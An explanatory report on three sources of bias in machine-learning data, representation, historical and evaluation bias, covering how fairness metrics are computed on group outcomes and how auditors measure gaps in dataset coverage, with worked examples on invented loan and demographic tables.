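# Representation bias, historical bias and evaluation bias in AI data: how each is measured and audited

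## Data about people, and how a model is scored on groups

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to make or support decisions about people. Developers fit a model to records of past cases, and staff then use it to predict the outcomes of new ones. Its predictions depend on whose cases were recorded and what the record-keepers wrote down, and its score depends on whom the developers tested it on. A model can have a good average score and still be wrong far more often for one group than for another.

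Researchers use the word "bias" for the causes of such failures. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, distinguish seven of them. This report covers three: representation bias (some people are sampled too little), historical bias (the data accurately record an unjust world) and evaluation bias (the test data do not reflect the people the model will be used on). A bias in this sense is a source of harm to a group, and the harm may be a refused loan or a stereotype repeated in a chatbot's answer. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the word is overloaded and say they keep it mainly because others already use it.

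Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, to mean that an estimate's average differs from the true value. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of delivery times that Amazon consistently estimates a few hours too early. This would be a statistical bias even if it affected every customer equally. A perfectly accurate estimate of a pay gap has no statistical bias, even if the gap is unjust.

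### One loan model, from first records to daily use

Suresh and Guttag follow a hypothetical loan-approval system through its whole life cycle. A team at the lender first chooses a *target population*, the people the dataset should describe. This could be everyone living in the state where the lender operates, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. The choice matters because a resident who has always paid cash belongs to the first population but quite possibly to neither of the others.

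The team can't collect records on the entire target population, so it works with a subset called the *development sample*. Who ends up in the sample depends on the collection method, because a search of public records and a survey will turn up different people. To check the sample's make-up, the team needs an outside count, such as a census, to use as the *reference population*. That count also has to cover the right people. If the target population is loan applicants, a census is not an exact match because it counts residents.

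For each person in the sample, the team then records *features*, the facts the model will use to make its prediction: debt history, number of credit cards, income and occupation. It also records a *label*, the outcome the model learns to predict, which here is whether the person paid back an earlier loan. This narrows the data, because a person whom every lender turned down never had a loan to pay back and so has no label.

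The team then cleans the data. It might fill gaps in credit histories by interpolating between known values, merge detailed occupations into broad ones, and rescale income to run from 0 to 1. Next, it splits the records. In Suresh and Guttag's example, 600 of the 1,000 records become *training data*, 100 become *validation data* and 300 become *test data*. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels in the training data as closely as possible. The team repeats this with several kinds of model and keeps the one that does best on the validation data. It uses the test data only after making that choice, so the reported score describes performance on people whose records weren't used to build the model, although they come from the same 1,000.

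Developers often also compare their model with others on a *benchmark*, a test dataset that many teams share. For the loan model, this could be a public collection of small-business loans. The benchmark's creators may have had a different target population in mind than the lender does.

The trained model gives each applicant a score, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and the lender decides how to act on it. The lender might approve everyone above a cut-off, or sort applicants into bands and send the uncertain ones to a loan officer. The cut-off is not part of training, but moving it can change who gets a loan as much as retraining the model would.

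The *use population* is the people on whom the lender uses the model after launch. Their applications and the model's outputs for them are the *inference data*. Suresh and Guttag stress that the use population is not guaranteed to match the development sample. Suppose the team had chosen people with credit cards as its target population. If the lender then released a phone app that attracted twenty-year-olds who had never had a credit card, the model would still produce a number for each of them.

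Inference data also differ from test data in that they arrive without labels. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only months or years later, and may never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The model's decisions shape the next dataset, because the applicants it approves are the ones who will have repayment records when the team retrains it.

### Protected attributes, groups and proxies

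Checking whether a model treats groups differently requires first choosing the groups. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination. For American lending, the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from a federal bank regulator, lists race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. Other laws have different lists, and many include disability. The legal definition of discrimination can also change. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes a new federal rule, effective July 21, 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers neutral practices that merely have unequal effects. The scores below measure unequal effects, so under that rule a bad score alone would not put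 an American lender in breach of the act.

An *intersectional group*, such as women over 65, combines two or more attributes. This is mathematically easy to handle, since one can treat each combination as another category. The textbook's chapter *Classification* points out that doing so does not capture the particular disadvantages that people in several protected categories may face. Combining attributes also quickly reduces the number of records in each group. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, and 300 test records spread evenly over them would leave seven or eight people in each.

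Deleting the protected attribute from the data usually fails as a safeguard because other variables can act as *proxies*, or stand-ins, for it. *Classification* gives the example of visiting the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female, far too weak to identify anyone's sex. But a browsing history contains hundreds of such weak hints, and a model that combines them can identify sex quite well. The same chapter cites work that predicted sex from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy. Deleting the proxies too is often undesirable because some of them are relevant in their own right. *Introduction* gives the example of the age at which a person began programming, which is correlated with gender but is also relevant to how experienced a job applicant is.

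"Proxy" can also mean a label that stands in for what someone actually wants to predict. A lender wants to know about "creditworthiness", which no instrument measures. *Introduction* notes that lenders made up this idea for their own purposes, and that it isn't a property people have or lack. The lender therefore uses a credit score or past repayment instead, just as courts' risk tools use arrests to stand for crimes. A poor proxy is worse in the label than among the features, because the model then learns to predict the wrong thing, whereas other features may make up for a poor one and limit the damage.

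### Scores, computed on 150 invented applicants

The table shows how an invented loan model treats 100 men and 50 women. It includes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Of these, approved | Would default | Of these, approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 48 | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| Women | 50 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 3 | 21 |

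The main score reported is usually accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. The model approved 66 people who would repay and refused 45 who would default, so it was right about 111 out of 150 people, or 74%. Its accuracy was 76% for men and 70% for women. Reporting scores separately for each group is called *disaggregated evaluation*. The differences in the other scores are harder to dismiss than this six-point difference, which many people would ignore.

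A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. If 60 of 100 men and 21 of 50 women get it, the rates are 60% and 42%. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women this is 42/60, or 0.70.

A well-known test for the impact ratio is the *four-fifths rule*. The EEOC (2024), the US regulator of discrimination at work, includes it in hiring guidelines that date from 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure works against a group. A smaller difference can still count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*,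 but the calculation is widely used beyond hiring. The invented lender fails the test, but it would have passed with a ratio of exactly 0.80 if it had approved 24 women instead of 21.

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two selection rates, here 18 percentage points. *Demographic parity* means that this gap is zero. A disparity can look small by the gap and large by the impact ratio, or the reverse. If a lender approves 3% of men and 2% of women, the gap is one percentage point, but the ratio is 0.67, which clearly fails the four-fifths rule. If it approves 90% of men and 75% of women, the gap is 15 points, but the ratio is 0.83, which passes, even though women are refused two and a half times as often as men.

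Unlike these figures, the *true positive rate* takes account of who would have repaid. It is the share approved among those who would repay, which is 48 of 60 men (80%) and 18 of 30 women (60%). The *false positive rate* is the share approved among those who would default, which is 12 of 40 men (30%) and 3 of 20 women (15%). Both rates are lower for women, so in effect they face a stricter standard, and the model rejects 40% of the women who would have repaid, compared with 20% of such men. Accuracy hides most of this difference because the model's extra errors on women who would repay are partly offset by its fewer errors on women who would default.

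Applicants and lenders may care about different columns, because a wrongful refusal harms an applicant who would have repaid, while a wrongful approval loses the lender money. Readers also need to check which outcome a source counts as "positive". In the table it is repayment, but *Classification* warns that developers of default-prediction models commonly use default, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative.

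Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued that demographic parity is the wrong target for two reasons. First, a model can satisfy it without helping qualified applicants. If the invented lender approves nine more women, all of whom will default, its selection rates become 60% for both men and women and its impact ratio is 1.0, but the women who would have repaid are no better off than before. Second, a model that makes no mistakes can violate it. If only 20 of the 50 women would repay, such a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and its ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule.

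They proposed *equal opportunity* instead: people who will repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In symbols, with Y = 1 for repayment, Ŷ = 1 for approval and A for the group,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The two sides are the groups' true positive rates, and the *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between them, which is 20 points in the table. Hardt and his co-authors also define a stricter condition, equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates too. A model without errors satisfies both conditions. A model with errors can often reach equal opportunity if each group has its own cut-off. In an example in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), a cut-off of 60% for one group and about 70% for the other gives both groups a true positive rate of about 63%. Some people will object to this remedy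 because it openly sets a different standard for each group.

Equal opportunity also has a weakness, since it treats the label as correct. According to *Classification*, if the record of who repaid already reflects unfair treatment, equalising error rates against that record does no good. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use the label, which is probably the best argument for continuing to report it.

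A *confidence interval* is a range around a measured score that shows how far chance alone could have moved it. The women's true positive rate rests on 30 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so if every woman's score fell by a tenth, the AUC among women would stay the same even though fewer of them would get loans.

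In the same paper, Hardt and his co-authors proved that two situations with different causes, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical group gaps. They call such measures "oblivious" because the calculation uses only the outcome, the prediction and the group. The 20-point gap in the table could come from a development sample with hardly any women in it, or from repayment records that are less reliable for women, and the lender could not determine which from those 150 rows alone.

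## How the three biases differ

The lender with the 20-point gap has to find out how its 150 rows came about, because a fix that works for one cause can be useless for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with an invented story about two co-workers. One, a medical researcher, trains a model on a hospital's past records to detect heart attacks, but it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the model had too few examples of women who had heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains it. Its performance on women improves.

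Suppose a manager hiring lab technicians trains a model on résumés and on ratings that people gave the candidates. The model turns out to be much less likely to predict that a woman is suitable. He collects many more records of women, but the model behaves as before. The ratings, which served as the labels, were supposed to capture how qualified each candidate was, but they also captured the raters' prejudice, and so did the ratings in the new records.

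### Where each bias enters

The 2019 version of Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* lists six sources of harm. Besides the three covered here, they are measurement bias (a feature or label captures its intended quantity less accurately for some groups), aggregation bias (one model is used for groups that need different ones) and deployment bias (people use the model for something other than its intended purpose). The 2021 version adds a seventh, learning bias (training choices widen differences in performance).

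*Historical bias* occurs when the world as it is or was leads a model to harmful outcomes, even if developers sampled and measured the data perfectly. *Representation bias* occurs when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then fails to generalise well to part of the use population. Both conditions must hold, so having few records for a group does not count as representation bias if the model works well for that group. *Evaluation bias* occurs when a benchmark does not represent the use population, and a badly chosen metric can make it worse.

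Suresh and Guttag also write the life cycle as a chain of functions. X stands for what the developers would like to know about each person, and Y for the outcome they would like to predict. A sampling function, s, selects the n people in the development sample from the N people in the target population. Two more functions turn the ideas into records: r turns X into the recorded features X′, and t turns Y into the recorded label Y′. Training produces a model, f, that predicts Y′ from X′. Finally, an evaluation function, k, compares the model's predictions with the labels of m test cases and gives a score, E:

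(X, Y) for N people → s → (X, Y) for n people → r, t → (X′, Y′) → training → f → k → E

In the hiring story, Y is how qualified a candidate is and Y′ is the rating. The problem is in t, the function that maps Y to Y′, so the co-worker's change to s, the sampling function, did not fix it.

Representation bias enters through s, or earlier, when developers define the target population. Data from Boston may not represent the population of Indianapolis, or even of Boston 30 years later. A hospital's records of an infectious disease may cover only people ill enough to come in for screening. Developers can repair this bias by changing who is in the sample, but that helps only if r and t were already sound. New features or a new training objective probably wouldn't fix it.

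Historical bias is present in X and Y across the whole population before anyone samples or records data, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove it. Suresh and Guttag still see a use for the sampling function s, because developers can deliberately over-sample or under-sample to make the development sample differ from the world in a chosen direction.

Evaluation bias affects the scoring method, k, or the test data, which are sampled and recorded separately from the training data. Developers can address it by scoring more groups separately or finding better test cases, but neither step changes the model's predictions, so they still have to repair the model afterwards. Evaluation bias can do wider damage than a flawed training set because many teams use the same benchmark to decide which models are good. For example, face-analysis benchmarks included few dark-skinned women, so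 developers had little reason to notice how badly their products worked for this group.

### Three diagnostic questions

Suresh and Guttag's definitions suggest three questions for diagnosis. Would perfect sampling, with every group in its true proportion, remove the problem? Would more data from the same source remove it? Would a different test set reveal it? Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of repairs, because a checklist might imply that a complete set of solutions exists.

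| Cause | Perfect sampling removes it? | More of the same data removes it? | A different test set reveals it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation bias, because sampling misses a group | Yes | No | Yes, if it includes the group |
| Representation bias, because the group is small | No | Often | Yes, with enough of the group and a separate score |
| Historical bias | No | No | No, if it reflects the same world |
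| Measurement bias | No | No | Only if its records are more accurate |
| Evaluation bias | No, if the benchmark stays the same | No | Yes |

Representation bias can arise because the sampling method misses a group or because the group is small in the population, and collecting more data the same way helps only in the second case. More hospital records of the infectious disease would add seriously ill patients but still nobody with a mild case, whereas a larger sample would include more members of a group that is merely small.

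### A small group, a search for "CEO" and a record of arrests

Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 pregnant people, so the model would probably be less reliable for them, even though the sampling was sound. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues use a similar example in their survey *Representation Bias in Data* (2021), and add that a sample can be balanced by age overall but not among pregnant people, few of whom may be over 40.

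A random sample of 20,000 people would include about 1,000 who are pregnant. Adding 950 pregnant people to the original sample of 1,000 would give the same number with 950 new records instead of 19,000. More data may not be enough if the model is too small. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Hooker and colleagues in which compact models did worse on data with under-represented attributes, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about the most frequent features.

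Testing can also hide the model's errors on pregnant patients. Suppose the model is right for 95% of other patients but only 60% of pregnant ones. Its overall accuracy on a perfectly proportional test set is about 93%, and would drop by just one point if its accuracy for pregnant patients fell to 40%. A bigger test set with the same proportions would give the same average, so the developers need to change k and score pregnant patients separately.

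In 2018, as Suresh and Guttag noted in the earlier paper, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched this proportion would show one woman in every 20 pictures. Adding more pictures would not change the proportion, and a test set of real chief executives would confirm that the results were accurate. The results could still reinforce a stereotype, and Suresh and Guttag think the people affected should have a say in whether that harm matters more than accuracy. Google raised the proportion of women in its results. If a search engine had shown one woman in 100, however, a count of chief executives would have exposed the error without anyone having to decide how many women ought to run companies.

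Courts' risk tools use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and the resulting bias is harder to classify. Police watch some communities more closely than others, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. This is measurement bias, because the error in the crime record differs between groups. It is easily mistaken for historical bias because its cause is largely historical.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between measurement bias and historical bias. In a heavily policed district, 100 of every 1,000 residents commit an offence in a year, and police arrest 40% of them. In a lightly policed district, 80 of every 1,000 commit an offence, and police arrest 20% of them. Arrest records therefore show 40 offenders per 1,000 in the first district and 16 in the second, a ratio of 2.5. A perfect record of crime would show a ratio of 1.25, so measurement bias has doubled it. The remaining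 difference may come from the conditions that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods, and it counts as historical bias if a model that reproduces it does harm. In practice, nobody knows what share of offenders police arrest in each district, so arrest records alone aren't enough to separate the two biases.

The answer also depends on what the model is for. If a police department wants to predict how many cells it will need, it needs to know about arrests themselves, and the same records measure those accurately. Any harm from them would then be due to historical bias. Auditors therefore can't classify a column of data without knowing what its users take it to mean. The same is true of medical spending. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used algorithm that treated health-care costs as a proxy for patients' needs and so favoured white patients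 over Black ones.

### Do the categories overlap too much?

A single problem can fall under several of the framework's categories. Arrest records, for example, can have both historical and measurement bias. A benchmark with historical, measurement or representation bias also causes evaluation bias. Suresh and Guttag accept this overlap, but say that describing the biases separately makes them "less confusing and easier to tackle".

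This is a good reply when the biases need different repairs, as they did for the heart-attack and hiring models. It also suggests that developers should check the labels before paying for more data, since data from new people helps only if the labels are sound. The reply is weaker for historical and measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag placed both in r and t in 2019, then moved historical bias to X and Y in 2021. The later version is clearer, but if the framework's own creators had to revise the distinction, other people will probably disagree about where one bias ends and the other begins.

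The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies these biases differently. Its report *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) divides biases into three groups: systemic, statistical and computational, and human. It classes historical bias as systemic and places representation, measurement and evaluation bias under "selection and sampling", a branch of the statistical group, although measurement can be poor even in a perfect sample.

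NIST's glossary repeats the 2019 definition of evaluation bias almost word for word, but it defines representation bias more narrowly, as the result of non-random sampling of subgroups. The example of the 5% who are pregnant does not fit this definition, because the sampling was random. It fits better under a separate entry, "uncertainty bias", which covers algorithms that favour groups with more training data. A developer who checked only for representation bias in NIST's sense could approve a dataset that is inadequate for pregnant patients.

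*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, divides the sources of bias into human cognitive biases, data biases and engineering decisions. It lists non-representative sampling as a data bias. It has no heading for evaluation bias among the sources, though it includes forms of testing among the treatments.

Societal bias, the heading closest to historical bias, is listed under human cognition, which is a doubtful place for it. The sociologist Mike Zajko objected when a NIST draft defined societal bias as "an adaptable byproduct of human cognition", and the final glossary does not contain that phrase. Schwartz and colleagues point out that institutions can disadvantage a group without conscious prejudice, simply because most people follow the existing rules. Training staff to think more fairly would not remove that kind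 of bias.

The schemes conflict most directly over word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns from large amounts of text to represent words. Embeddings link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. Suresh and Guttag treat this as a standard example of historical bias, while ISO/IEC describes the prejudice in language as a cause of non-representative sampling. Even a complete collection of everything people have written, which would have no sampling problem, would probably contain the same stereotypes. This favours Suresh and Guttag's reading.

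### Three meanings of "representative"

People who agree that a dataset should be representative may still want different datasets. If 5% of a population is pregnant, a sample of 1,000 that matches the population's proportions has 50 pregnant people. A sample with equal numbers of pregnant and non-pregnant people has 500. A sample designed to have enough people from each group has whatever minimum the developers set, perhaps 200.

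Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the proportional meaning of "representative" to Anders Kiaer, who in 1895 proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a survey could cover a sample instead of everyone. Kiaer wanted the sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population, and some of the institute's members thought the idea dangerous. More recently, Buolamwini and Raji advocated equal numbers, coining "user-representative" for datasets with the same number of people from each user group. Chasalow and Levy also note that researchers use "representation bias" both for a sample that is out of proportion and for a small group that fares badly in a proportional one. Over-sampling the small group fixes the latter problem but makes the sample disproportionate.

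*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes two opposing aims for a sample, reflection and coverage. A sample that reflects the population gives the right averages, while one that covers it includes its full variety, but its unadjusted averages will usually be wrong.

Weights can correct the averages when a sample over-represents some groups. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an American health survey that over-sampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, after which researchers weighted the answers to match the population. But weighting cannot make data from 50 pregnant people as informative as data from 200, which is a strong practical reason to over-sample small groups from the start.

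Most dataset creators seem to have coverage in mind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. Of these, 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to a miniature of the population, and a paper could count toward both. Of 32 papers at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, 27 appealed to coverage and 10 to a miniature. Across both conferences, 12 papers called their data representative without justification.

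A sample also cannot match the population in every respect. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its creators could balance only one attribute at a time because combining attributes, such as race and gender, left too few pictures in some categories.

For representation bias, "enough of each" is the most useful of the three meanings, because the definition depends on whether the model works for the group. Equal numbers do not guarantee that, since one group may be harder to predict than another. The choice of meaning also affects what counts as evaluation bias. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag wanted test populations to "equally represent" the parts of the use population, and a benchmark with 5% pregnant patients does not meet that requirement. The 2021 definition requires only that the benchmark represent the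 use population, which a proportional benchmark arguably does.

### Why historical bias requires a judgement

Comparing a sample with a census or patient register can reveal representation bias, such as too few women in the sample, but it can't reveal historical bias in accurate data, because those data already match the outside count. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag called historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world". Identifying it requires judging how the world differs from the values a model should reflect.

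One objection is that people will then call any fact they dislike a bias. ISO/IEC partly avoids this problem by using "bias" for systematic differences in treatment and "fairness" for their effects on people, and it leaves fairness undefined because views of it vary so much. But someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable. ISO/IEC gives the example of age, which many people would reject as a basis for hiring but which can be critical in choosing a medical treatment. Age might predict the outcome equally well in both settings. An auditor can measure the size of a difference, but has to argue separately that it is harmful and should state that argument openly.

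Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute of this kind from the 1880s. American life insurers charged African Americans the same premiums as white customers but paid only two-thirds of the benefit. They justified this by citing higher death rates among African Americans in the 1870 census and other data, and argued that the difference would be permanent. Activists won laws against the practice in several Northern states, beginning in 1884.

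Chasalow and Levy explain that the activists made two arguments. The first was that death rates recorded so soon after slavery were a poor guide to the future of free people, a claim that later statistics could test. The second was that people had a right to equal treatment in insurance even if the difference in death rates never went away. Mortality tables could not prove or refute this second argument.

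## Counting who is missing from a table of records

When every record includes the person's group, developers can look for representation bias by counting the records from each group. An auditor can compare these counts with an outside population, with one another, or with a fixed minimum. These comparisons often give different results for the same dataset. Images, speech and web text usually lack group labels and need other methods.

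### Comparing a sample with a reference population

Suppose a lender has a development sample of 1,000 people and knows the age distribution of its reference population. The figures here are invented.

| Age | Share of reference population | Records expected | Records found | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 200 | 240 | 1.20 |
| 30–44 | 25% | 250 | 280 | 1.12 |
| 45–64 | 35% | 350 | 340 | 0.97 |
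| 65 and over | 20% | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |

The *ratio of shares* is a group's share of the sample divided by its share of the reference population. For people aged 65 and over, the ratio is 0.7, meaning the sample has 70% as many of them as a proportional sample would.

A *chi-square test* checks whether chance could explain such differences. For each group, the auditor takes the difference between the number of records found and the number expected, squares it and divides by the number expected. The four results add up to 29.9. With four groups, random sampling would produce a total above 7.8 only about one time in 20, so this sample probably wasn't random.

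The total also depends on sample size. A sample of 100 people with the same shares would score 3.0 and pass. A sample of 100,000 in which each share was off by half a percentage point would score about 42 and fail, although few people would worry about a gap that small. The test is therefore useful for checking how a sample came about, but a poor measure of how serious the shortage is.

A *divergence* measures how much two distributions differ, and it doesn't automatically grow with the sample size. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a group's share of the dataset and q is its share of the reference population, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all groups. It is about 0.016 for the lender's sample and 0.0002 for the sample of 100,000. It can mislead when a group is missing from the dataset, because that group's term is then zero. If the auditor swaps p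 and q, the missing group makes the divergence infinite.

The total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Here it is 0.07, so 7% of the records would have to move to another age group for the sample to match. None of these summary numbers shows which group is underrepresented, so an auditor should report the ratios too.

All of these measures depend on the choice of reference population. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, suggest starting with everyone the model could affect, which for a hiring tool might be the active workforce. After launch, they have the auditor check whether the people using the system match that population. They warn against comparing users with the training data instead, because if that data is skewed, an equally skewed set of users would pass the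 check. They also note that the correct reference shares are often less well known for combinations of sex and race than for sex alone.

A dataset can match the population closely on one attribute but not on others. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compared CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentences for testing stereotypes, with US population figures. The collection was close to those figures on gender but not on race, nationality or disability.

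A simpler measure, from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), is the difference between an advantaged group's share of the dataset and a disadvantaged group's share. If a dataset is 70% one group and 30% the other, the difference is 40 percentage points. Whether that is a problem depends on the target population. If the smaller group also makes up 30% of that population, the dataset is proportional.

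### Representation rate and coverage

An auditor without a reference population can still compare the groups. The *representation rate* is the number of records in the smallest group divided by the number in the largest, so groups of equal size give a rate of 1. *Coverage* is the number of records in a group, which the auditor compares with a minimum.

Shahbazi and colleagues compare representation rate and coverage on a dataset of 1,000 men and women in which women are the minority. A representation rate of 0.8 requires at least 445 women, because 445/555 is just over 0.8 and 444/556 is just under. A coverage threshold of 100 requires only 100 women, even if the dataset had a million men.

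They consider the representation rate the stronger guarantee, but harder to meet. It can conflict with proportional sampling. By their figures, about 7% of the US population is of Asian descent and 75% is white, so a perfectly proportional sample would have a rate of at most 0.09. The rate also ignores the size of the dataset. A dataset of eight women and ten men has a rate of 0.8 but is too small to train a model on.

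When there are more than two groups, auditors can calculate a rate for each by dividing its count by the largest group's count. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) gives the example of 600 job applicants, of whom 100 have a high-school degree, 300 a bachelor's and 200 a master's. The rates are 0.33, 1 and 0.67. If the coverage threshold is 150, only the high-school group falls below it. Deleting 100 applicants with bachelor's degrees would raise the high-school group's rate to 0.5 without giving the model any more data about that group.

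*Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of datasets for recognising facial expressions, uses measures that take all the groups into account. One is an effective number of groups, which is 1 if everyone belongs to the same group and rises to the actual number of groups if they are all the same size. Another is an evenness score from 0 to 1. For the 600 applicants, the usual formulas based on entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) give 2.7 effective groups out of three and an evenness of 0.92. These numbers look reassuring even though one group is a third the size of another, so the measures are better for comparing whole datasets than for finding an underrepresented group.

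### Searching combinations of attributes

Counting one attribute at a time can miss intersectional groups. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) developed a way to search all combinations of attribute values in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. They describe each group by a *pattern*, which has either a value or an X, meaning "any", for each attribute. With the attributes sex, race and marital status, the pattern (female, X, married) matches all married women.

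Shahbazi and colleagues use these three attributes as an example, with two sexes, four races and two marital statuses, which give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 full combinations. Since each attribute can also be X, there are (2 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 45 patterns. One pattern matches everybody, 8 specify one attribute, 20 specify two and 16 specify all three.

The *pattern graph* links each pattern to the patterns that specify one more attribute, so "women" is a parent of "married women", which is a parent of "married Black women". A pattern is *covered* if it matches at least the minimum number of records. A *maximal uncovered pattern* is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered, so it describes a gap as broadly as possible.

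This invented dataset of 1,000 people shows how the search works with a threshold of 30.

| Race | Single men | Married men | Single women | Married women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 180 | 200 | 160 | 156 | 696 |
| Black | 45 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 160 |
| Hispanic | 35 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 120 |
| Asian | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 24 |

A search from the top starts with all 1,000 people and then counts the eight groups defined by one attribute. Only the Asian group, with 24 people, falls short. No group within it can have more than 24 people, so the search can skip all eight narrower groups, such as married Asian women. It then checks the remaining combinations of two and three attributes and finds one more gap, married Hispanic women. The dataset has only 10 of them, although it has 40 Hispanic women, 55 married Hispanic people and 204 married women.

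The search counted 37 of the 45 patterns. Ten patterns are uncovered, but the auditor needs to read only two, "Asian" and "married Hispanic women".

Pruning also works in the other direction, because if a narrow group has enough people, every broader group that contains it must too. Asudeh and colleagues' second algorithm uses this by starting with the full combinations and adding up their counts. It is slow when most patterns are uncovered, whereas the search from the top is slow when most are covered. Their third algorithm, DeepDiver, goes down through the graph until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then climbs to the broadest uncovered pattern above it. It can then ignore everything directly above and below that pattern.

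The reduction in computation matters more as attributes are added. Counting every pattern did not finish within the time limit in any test on data about Airbnb properties and diamonds. But no algorithm can be fast in every case, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. With a threshold of 50, a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand of these patterns. Only one specified a single attribute and fewer than 40 specified two, so an auditor can reasonably start with these broadest gaps.

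ProPublica, a news organisation, published records of 6,889 people for its investigation of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Asudeh and colleagues searched these records for gaps by sex, age, race and marital status, with a threshold of 10 records. Each value on its own met the threshold, but combinations of values produced 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which specified only two attributes. One of these was widowed Hispanic people. The dataset had only two, both of whom had reoffended several times, and a model could easily treat this as typical of the group.

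Filling the gaps can take many more new records than there are gaps. In the invented table, adding 6 Asian people would cover each attribute value on its own, but covering every pair would take 36 more people, and covering every full combination would take 116. Developers can add fewer people if each one fills several gaps. If they recruited separately for Asian men, Asian women, single Asian people and married Asian people, they would add 72 people to cover the pairs, twice as many as necessary. Finding the smallest set of additions is computationally hard in general, so Asudeh and colleagues use an approximation that repeatedly picks the kind of person who fills the most remaining gaps.

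### Impossible combinations and rare people

Some patterns are empty because no such person exists, and an auditor can't tell these from real gaps using the counts alone. Asudeh and colleagues therefore have an expert write rules that exclude meaningless combinations before anyone collects more data. The rules matter even more when developers fill gaps with artificial records. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a program that generates patients with a high obesity level and a body mass index below 18, which is underweight.

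These rules can also exclude real people. For the COMPAS data, Asudeh and colleagues excluded anyone under 20 who was not single, although some teenagers are married. They give pregnant men as an example of an impossible combination, as do Shahbazi and colleagues, but some transgender men become pregnant. A hospital that adopted this rule would stop looking for a group that its model might well serve badly. It would be safer to exclude only true contradictions and to list rare combinations separately, with the reason for not collecting more records of them.

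### Finding the group that differs most from a census

Coverage search does not use a reference population. Comparing every intersectional group with a census is difficult because there can be billions of groups, most of them with few or no records. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, proposed looking for the single group whose share differs most between two datasets. If μ(S) is the share of group S in the training data and ν(S) its share in the census, the *maximum subgroup discrepancy* is

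MSD = max over all groups S of |μ(S) − ν(S)|.

Suppose that young men, young women, older men and older women each make up a quarter of a population. A sample of 1,000 has 350 young men, 150 young women, 150 older men and 350 older women. It has 500 men and 500 women, and 500 young and 500 older people, so it matches the population on sex and age separately. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is 10 percentage points, and the search returns one of the four combinations as the subgroup with that discrepancy.

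The method finds this group without listing all the others. It mixes the records from both datasets and looks for the one description, such as "female and over 65", that best predicts which dataset a record came from. An optimisation program can usually prove that the description it finds is the best possible.

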